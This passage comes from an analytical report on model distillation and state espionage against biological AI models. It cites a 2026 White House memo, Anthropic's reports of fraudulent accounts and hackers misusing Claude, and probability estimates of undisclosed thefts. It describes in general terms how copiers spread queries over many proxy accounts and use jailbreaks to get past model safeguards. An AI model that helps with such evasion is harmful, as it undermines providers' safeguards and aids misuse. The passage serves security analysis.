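Here P is the probability the new model gives to the original's answer, and ln is the natural logarithm. When P is 0.5, the loss is about 0.69, and if training raises P to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.11. By the end of training, the new model tends to answer as the original would, although its weights differ and it may be a different size.

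Language models sold as a service suit this method well. A single answer can contain a page of worked reasoning, so the new model can learn a great deal from each one. The copier can start with a free model that has already learned grammar and general knowledge from public text, and then add only the abilities that model lacks. The copier's questions are also hard to pick out because millions of legitimate customers ask about every subject.

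The provider can limit or close suspicious accounts, so a copier spreads its questions over many accounts. According to The Next Web, Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, said that three Chinese AI companies had created 24,000 fraudulent accounts and held more than 16 million exchanges with the model. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which an ordinary customer could easily reach in a few months.

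### The American accusation of April 2026

In a memo to federal agencies on 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused foreign organisations of distilling leading American models in "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns". According to the memo, as quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*, the copiers used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", which hide who is sending the requests, and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards.

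Kratsios accused "foreign entities, principally based in China", as quoted in *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale Distilling of AI Models*. Some headlines went further, and Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) calls the accused "China-backed actors". Kratsios's description would fit a private company in Hangzhou even if no official knew what it was doing. An accusation against Chinese companies is weaker evidence about the Chinese state than the indictments that describe intelligence officers giving instructions.

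Kratsios wrote that the government "has information indicating" the campaigns, but he did not show that information. The most specific public figures come from Anthropic, which named DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI. In February, OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. Both accusers can see account records that outsiders can't, but they compete with the companies they accuse and could benefit from sanctions on them. The day before the memo, a committee of the House of Representatives advanced a bill that would authorise such sanctions and create a public list of those responsible, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The Associated Press reported, in a story carried by PBS News (2026), that the administration promised to work with American AI companies to identify the copying.

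The copies are imperfect, whereas stealing the weights would give the thief the whole model. According to The Signal's *US warns of ‘industrial-scale’ efforts by China to extract AI technology* (2026), the copies do not fully match the abilities of the leading American models but let foreign developers build comparable products at much lower cost.

Beijing's usual denials of hacking do not settle the matter, because a company can distil a model without hacking anyone. An academic analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai responds to the memo more directly, though it is not an official denial. It describes the accusation as part of a new round of technology controls and attributes it to American unease about China's progress in AI, especially its open-source models. This argument is mainly about motive, and the American government could have that motive even if the copying took place.

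### Distilling a biological model

The American accusation concerns general models and contains no evidence that anyone has distilled a private biological model. But distillation works in biology. To train AlphaFold 2, DeepMind first had a version of the model predict about 350,000 protein structures that nobody had determined by experiment, then used the most confident predictions as extra training examples. An outsider could do the same with the predictions of someone else's model.

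How much the outsider would learn from each request depends on what the model returns. A model that predicts structures gives a position for every atom, often thousands of them, so one request reveals a lot. A model that predicts how strongly a drug binds to a protein may return a single number, so the outsider would need a huge number of requests to copy it, but could focus on the one family of proteins that mattered to them.

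A daily limit on predictions per account is good protection only if the developer can stop one organisation from opening thousands of accounts. If a service allows each account 20 predictions a day, collecting a million would take about 137 years with one account but just over two days with 24,000. Detecting multiple accounts run by one organisation should be easier in biology, where there are far fewer genuine users and most work on a small set of proteins. But a drug company may have a legitimate reason to test a million molecules against one protein, so a large number of requests does not prove that someone is copying the model.

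OpenAI's vetting of customers for GPT-Rosalind would make it hard to open thousands of false accounts, so anyone trying to copy the model would probably have to take over genuine ones.

A distilled copy also inherits the original's mistakes. A copier can often detect faulty software from a language model in seconds by running it, but needs a laboratory experiment to find out that a molecule doesn't bind to a protein as a biological model predicted. Without that experiment, the copier may train the error into its own model. Stolen weights would contain the same errors, but not the new ones added by imperfect imitation.

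The greatest obstacle to distillation is that outsiders cannot query many of the most valuable models, such as IsoDDE. To distil one of these, a copier would need help from an employee or partner, or would have to break into the network first. An intruder already inside the network would usually do better to copy the weights.

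## What the espionage record predicts about biological models

Nobody has publicly shown a state stealing a biological model, so anyone who expects such thefts has to reason from what states have done to drug and vaccine research. The argument has three steps:

1. States steal biomedical research that they need and cannot soon produce themselves.
2. Some unreleased biological models are research of that kind.
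3. Therefore states will try to steal those models.

Published authors have mostly made this argument about general-purpose models. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article that predates the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan, argues that Beijing would most want the models American companies test and use internally. China could use them for hacking and weapons, or distil them into smaller models, which would get around American limits on advanced chip sales to China. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, argues that closed models attract attackers ranging from amateur hackers to nation-states because they cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop and are, on average, more capable than open ones. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that adversaries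 who stole model weights could erase years of technological advantage.

These reasons apply poorly to biology. Biological models are comparatively cheap to train, so stealing one would not save much money or many scarce chips. The reason to steal one would have to be the private data it was trained on.

Most biosecurity specialists worry about someone misusing a model, and say little about a foreign service stealing one. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes checks on who may use risky models. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* is mainly about terrorists. Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* comes closer to addressing theft by states. It recommends that the United States keep its lead over rivals in AI and biotechnology, and criticizes the lack of a comprehensive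 federal regime requiring developers to secure their model weights. But its opening scenario is an attack by one person with minimal training. No one seems to have published the argument that pharmaceutical espionage is a precedent for the theft of biological models, which may be why there is no published criticism of it.

### Do states steal the research they need?

There is strong evidence that states try to steal biomedical research, but much weaker evidence that they succeed. In the July 2020 news report *Coronavirus Vaccine Data Are Targets for Foreign Hackers*, Heidt described Russian hackers as "targeting" institutions and two Chinese hackers as "attempting" to steal vaccine information. Six years later, the European Medicines Agency is the only victim of the 2020 campaigns whose stolen files outsiders have seen.

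An emergency apparently turns a state's hackers towards medicine only if the state already has capable ones. Almost every government needed a COVID-19 vaccine in 2020, but the accusers named groups linked to only five countries, and investigators already knew most of those groups from other intrusions.

A state's need is useful as an explanation for theft only when outsiders can see it independently, as they can with an epidemic or a war. If the need is inferred from the theft, every theft confirms the argument. The war in Ukraine, fought largely with drones, provides a recent example of a visible need. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking operator and colleagues who used the company's Claude models for espionage. Anthropic considers the evidence consistent with Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for APT29, the group accused of targeting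 vaccine research in 2020. The hackers copied mailboxes in bulk from at least two makers of drone components. They also stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how it was built.

If Anthropic's attribution is correct, the same intelligence service targeted vaccine research during a pandemic and drone software during a war. The drone case also shows that such a group will steal specialised software and has people who can reverse-engineer it.

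The claim that states steal what they cannot soon produce has less support. China had experienced vaccine manufacturers in 2020, and Russia's Gamaleya institute already had its own viral vectors. East Germany gained most from stolen technology in the industries where it was closest to West Germany's level. The cases instead support the premise that some states with established hacking groups try to copy biomedical research soon after events make it useful to them, whether or not they could develop it themselves.

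### Are unreleased models research of that kind?

If a developer withholds a model's weights but publishes its code and training data, the main obstacle to reproducing the model is the cost of training, which a state can pay. The espionage precedent therefore applies only to models whose weights and training data are both private. Carter and Butchello note that many drug companies treat both their data and their tools as proprietary and guard them carefully.

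Even a very good private model might not provide the information an intelligence service wants. In February 2020, a model could have predicted the shapes of the new virus's proteins from its public genome. An intelligence officer in Shanghai could not have used it to learn how fast the disease was spreading in America or what American virologists thought of the Chinese response, but might have learned this from the virologists' email. A model most resembles what states have tried to steal when it captures the results of years of experiments on a question the state already has, such as which antibodies still work after a virus mutates.

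The argument also assumes that an intelligence officer knows the model exists. In cases where there is some evidence of how hackers chose their material, they searched by person, institution or subject. Drug companies rarely describe their internal models, so such a search would miss most of them. IsoDDE is an exception, because Isomorphic Labs announced it publicly.

The premise is probably true of a small number of models. The number depends on how much better private models are than public ones, which outsiders cannot measure.

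### Five predictions and what would refute them

States should become more interested in a biological model soon after an outbreak makes it useful. In 2020, interest in the coronavirus rose within weeks. The group linked to Vietnam sent its first email to a Chinese ministry on 6 January, Li Xiaoyu allegedly probed a vaccine company on 25 January, and Xu Zewei's officer allegedly asked for virologists' mailboxes on about 22 February. UNC6508's search for "chikungunya" may be a later example. If a dangerous new virus appeared in a country with active hacking groups, those groups should start looking within about two months for laboratories that model its proteins or design antibodies against it. This prediction would be refuted if several security companies compared attempts on such laboratories during an outbreak with attempts in the previous year and found no increase. Nobody published that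 comparison for 2020, so the pandemic is a weak test of the prediction.

National plans should also raise state hackers' interest in biological models, though more slowly. This prediction is based on NegativeGlimmer's intrusion at a South Korean AI and robotics company, which ESET linked to Made in China 2025. Because that plan covers so many industries, a better test would compare how often the same hackers attack industries inside and outside it. If the rates were similar, the prediction would be wrong.

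Intruders are likely to take emails, passwords and experimental data before they take model weights. UNC6508 collected passwords for more than a year and then began copying emails, and Xu's officer allegedly wanted mailboxes. Emails can also help a thief find the model.

There are two reasons to doubt this prediction. First, the apparent order may partly reflect what investigators can see. Google could see that UNC6508 was copying emails because it ran the account that received them, but a model file leaving by another route might have gone unnoticed. Second, hackers have less reason to be selective than they used to. Anthropic says the Russian-linked hackers used AI to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. With that help, a thief can copy everything on a server and look for the models afterwards. The prediction would fail if logs from several confirmed thefts showed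 intruders copying model weights first, or ignoring emails and data altogether.

Hackers are also likely to breach universities, suppliers and cloud accounts before the best-defended developer. Chinese hackers reportedly entered the European Medicines Agency through a German university, and UNC6508 entered its targets' networks through survey software. Whitsell and colleagues found that the group's malware included extra steps to persist on servers in Amazon's cloud. To reach hotel guests such as officials and drone manufacturers, the Russian-linked hackers that Anthropic described broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi. Suspected members of the ShinyHunters criminal group broke into one software provider and used that access to extract data from about 200 of its customers.

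A thief could take a gated model from a university that holds a copy. For a fully private model, the thief would have to look to the developer's cloud provider, contractors and commercial partners. The prediction is that thieves will get in through a partner, a supplier or a stolen account. It would be wrong if the first few confirmed thefts began inside developers' own networks, with no sign that the hackers had used any of these.

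Contract hackers will probably steal models they think they can sell. Li allegedly demanded $15,000 for a company's source code, and the Justice Department says contractors sell to other buyers what the Chinese government does not want. FulcrumSec claimed that Chinese buyers were interested in what it took from Novo Nordisk. A well-known model would be easier to sell than a narrow one built for a single company's compounds. This prediction has the least support, because nobody has documented a contractor selling a model. Leaked price lists or chat records could refute it if they showed that contractors had repeatedly gained access to private models but left them alone or failed to sell them.

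### Which models would states want most?

A state is more likely to want a model if it can use the model for many purposes, cannot get a close substitute, and knows the model exists. The ranking below is a judgement based on those three conditions, and no one has measured demand directly. It ranks interest rather than ease of theft, and the models a state wants most may be the hardest to steal.

| Rank | Kind of model | Why a state might want it | What reduces its interest |
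|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unreleased general models with strong biological skills | Useful for hacking, weapons and science as well as biology | Strong models from the state's own companies |
| 2 | Broad private drug-design systems, such as IsoDDE | Famous, useful for many diseases, closed to outsiders | Free models that are catching up |
| 3 | Models trained on private measurements of viruses, antibodies or vaccines | No free substitute if the data are private | Little urgency between outbreaks |
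| 4 | Models trained on patients' genomes or medical records | May reveal something about the people in the data | The records themselves reveal far more |
| 5 | Narrow models built for one company's compounds | Could save a direct competitor some experiments | Few users, and outsiders rarely know of them |
| 6 | Gated and open models | Gated weights may come with private extras | Free downloads, or an application form |

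General models rank first mainly for reasons unrelated to biology. They are not biological AI models in the narrow sense, but the ranking includes them because they increasingly operate specialised models for their users. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an association of leading AI developers, says that combining the two may create biosecurity risks that neither presents to the same degree alone. A state that stole a biological model might need a capable general model to get the most out of it.

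In an outbreak, virus and antibody models would probably become the top targets for state theft, because a model trained on private measurements of related viruses might help a government respond.

The prediction of theft is least certain for models trained on patients' data. Chan and colleagues describe attacks that recover parts of a model's training data or reveal whether a particular person's record was in it. But a spy who wants genetic data usually has easier ways to get it. In 2023, intruders exposed genetic and ancestry data from millions of users of the ancestry company 23andMe by trying passwords that had leaked from other sites, according to the Belfer Center.

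### Would free and Chinese models remove the need?

China may have little reason to steal a protein model if biologists can download an excellent one for free and Chinese laboratories build many of their own. This objection is strong for tasks that free models do well, such as predicting the shape of an ordinary protein, because a spy would take a serious risk for a small improvement.

China can build good biological models itself, which gives it less reason to steal foreign ones. This reduces its interest in private data less, because a Chinese laboratory cannot use engineering skill to work out what an American company found in its experiments. Having good models also makes stolen material easier to use, and a laboratory with its own model can tell within days whether a foreign one is better. China may therefore need foreign models less than Iran or North Korea does and still gain more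 from a theft. For countries with few specialists, a free model already offers more than most of them can use.

The objection is therefore a reason to consider data theft more likely relative to weight theft. It would be stronger if private models lost their lead altogether. Independent tests could show whether they have, if companies allowed the testing.

### The accusers choose which cases to publish

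Governments and companies publish a small part of what they know, for their own reasons. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases for its report and that they are not typical, but others rarely explain their choices. Western governments have no reason to expose their own or their allies' intelligence services, so the near absence of Western hackers from the pharmaceutical cases is little evidence of whether Western services steal drug research.

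An invented example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose hackers from states hostile to the West carried out 60 intrusions into medical research and hackers from other states carried out 40. If accusers published 20% of the hostile states' intrusions and 2% of the rest, the public would learn of about 12 from the hostile states and, on average, fewer than one from the others. The hostile states would account for 94% of the published cases but 60% of all the intrusions.

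Accusations can also reinforce each other. The Straits Times quotes Google's Luke McNamara, who found UNC6508's methods broadly consistent with Chinese-linked hacking seen over many years. Analysts have to compare a new group with known ones because it has no history of its own. But if earlier attributions were partly wrong, analysts who rely on resemblance will repeat the error.

This bias makes the cases a poor guide to which countries will target biological models, since the record depends on whom the accusers chose to name. The cases are a better guide to methods, because German broadcasters, American prosecutors, Dutch newspaper sources and a Slovak security company had different reasons to publish. Between them, they described stolen passwords, long stays inside networks and entry through less protected systems. But investigators can only describe the methods they detect.

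### Have states stolen biology for weapons?

No public case shows a state breaking into a network to obtain biology for a weapon. Two campaigns came near the subject.

One was a phishing campaign that Kaspersky reported in June 2018. The hackers, whom Kaspersky called Olympic Destroyer after their sabotage of that year's Winter Olympics, sent deceptive documents to European organisations that protect against chemical and biological threats. One document mentioned a conference run by Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss institute. Kaspersky's *Olympic Destroyer widens sphere of interest* lists targets in the Netherlands, Germany, France, Switzerland and Ukraine, along with financial organisations in Russia.

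Most of the laboratory targets were connected to the conference, according to Engadget's *Olympic hackers may be attacking chemical warfare prevention labs* (2018). Spiez had recently helped investigate the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian double agent, with a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. If Russia sent the emails, it might have wanted to learn what the investigators had found, not how to make a weapon. Kaspersky also thought the emails might be reconnaissance for sabotage.

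The hackers' identity is also uncertain. Kaspersky did not name a state, and it had already found that the same team planted false clues pointing to North Korea's Lazarus Group. The Council on Foreign Relations' database entry *Targeting of financial and chemical organizations in Europe* (2018) lists Russia as the suspected sponsor and classifies the incident as espionage.

The other is the campaign that American prosecutors attribute to the MSS's Hainan branch. Its hackers allegedly sought research on Ebola, Marburg virus and tularemia, and searched the National Institutes of Health's network for the office that handles biodefence. American and Soviet scientists once studied tularemia as a weapon, so research on it is closer to weapons-relevant biology than anything in the COVID-19 cases. But the Ebola and Marburg material concerned vaccines or treatments, which any government with travellers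 or workers in Africa might want, and prosecutors did not allege a weapons purpose.

A target's field of research rarely reveals the spies' motive, because the same knowledge often serves both peaceful and harmful purposes. Carter and Butchello give the example of a tool that predicts how readily an emerging virus spreads, which can guide vaccine design or help someone make the virus worse. Anthropic had the same difficulty even when it could read users' requests. Its September 2026 report included five cases of scientists using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons, according to CNA's *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse*. One researcher, in a region where Anthropic does not offer its service, spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Volz, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological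 weapons*, reported that the company could not tell whether the research was legitimate. Anthropic did not name the institutions or countries. These cases involved misuse of a service, with no break-in.

Specialists disagree about how much attention state bioweapons programmes deserve. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, considers terrorists and other hostile non-state groups "far more likely to create bioweapons". It also says that security strong enough to keep out a superpower is implausible, and recommends defending model weights against terrorists and disloyal employees instead. An article in Time argues that the focus on a lone terrorist with a virus has left state threats dangerously under-examined. States have run large bioweapons programmes before. According to CSIS, the American one employed about 4,500 people during the Second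 World War, and Japan's about 3,000.

Judging by those staff numbers, a state would probably need laboratories and trained people far more than a stolen model. It could also start from a free model instead of stealing one. CSIS reports that the developers of the first Evo model left harmful viral data out of its training, and that users restored the data by training the model further.

A state could steal a virus model to design a vaccine, keep the weights, and later use them for something else. A public-health motive in 2026 would therefore give little reassurance about what a later government might do with the weights ten years on, though it would not be evidence of a weapons programme either.

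### How much does silence show?

As of December 2025, nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights. Whether this suggests that states aren't stealing them depends on how many thefts would have become public. If *n* thefts occur, and each becomes public with probability *p* independently of the others, the chance that none becomes public is:

chance of silence = (1 − *p*)^*n*

The table shows the result for some illustrative values. Nobody knows the real value of *p* or *n*.

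| Chance that each theft becomes public | 1 theft | 3 thefts | 10 thefts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 86% | 60% |
| 20% | 80% | 51% | 11% |
| 50% | 50% | 13% | 0.1% |

If each theft had a 20% chance of becoming public, three thefts would all stay secret about half the time. A chance that low is plausible because several things have to happen before the public hears of a theft. For example, the victim might have a 60% chance of discovering the intrusion, then a 60% chance of finding out that the hackers copied a model. After that, there might be a 70% chance of linking the hackers to a state and an 80% chance that someone publishes the case. Together these give 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 20%.

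The lack of public reports is still weak evidence against theft. A reader might start out thinking it equally likely that states have stolen no biological models or three. The chance of seeing no reports is 100% if there were no thefts and 51% if there were three, so the probability of three thefts falls from 50% to 0.51 ÷ (1 + 0.51), or about 34%. The same reader could be more confident that there had not been 14 thefts, because the chance of seeing no reports would then be under 5%.

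The formula assumes that each theft is exposed independently of the others, which may be wrong. If one team stole three models using the same malware, a company that discovered the malware would probably expose all three thefts, and otherwise all three would stay hidden. The chance that none is exposed would then be close to 80% instead of 51%.

Time matters even more, because cases of medical and industrial espionage often take years to become public.

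| Intrusion | Earliest known date | Became public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola research facility | November 2012 | 2021 | More than 8 years |
| Biotech company hacked by APT41 | May 2015 | 2019 | About 4 years |
| Texas university, allegedly by Xu Zewei | February 2020 | July 2025 | More than 5 years |
| Operation CuckooBees | At least 2019 | May 2022 | About 3 years |
| Medical institution hacked by UNC6508 | September 2023 | June 2026 | 2 years 9 months |

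The median of the five delays is about four years. Intrusions that fail, or that defenders catch early, can become public within months, as those by the group linked to Vietnam did in 2020. But the five delays may be shorter than is typical for successful intrusions, because the table can't include cases that are still secret.

IsoDDE has been public knowledge only since February 2026. If half of all thefts eventually come to light, and half of those do so within four years at a steady rate, only about 8% of thefts would be public after one year. If three thefts had occurred, there would be a 78% chance that none was public by then. On these assumptions, the lack of reported thefts from the past year is almost worthless as evidence that none happened. A lack of reported thefts from 2020 would be stronger evidence, but few private biological models were worth stealing then.

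Criminals who want a ransom announce what they have taken, so their thefts are far more likely to become public than thefts by spies. The Novo Nordisk case became known within days of the company's announcement partly because FulcrumSec wanted attention. So the first well-documented thefts of biological models will probably involve criminals, even if states are stealing more.

AI could make a state's theft either harder or easier to expose. Investigators have used a hacker's sophistication as a clue that a state is behind an operation, but Anthropic's investigators say it is no longer a reliable sign, because AI lets individuals do what once took a well-funded team. But Anthropic could describe the Russian-linked campaign in such detail because the hackers were using its models, which gave it a view of the operation that the victims did not have.
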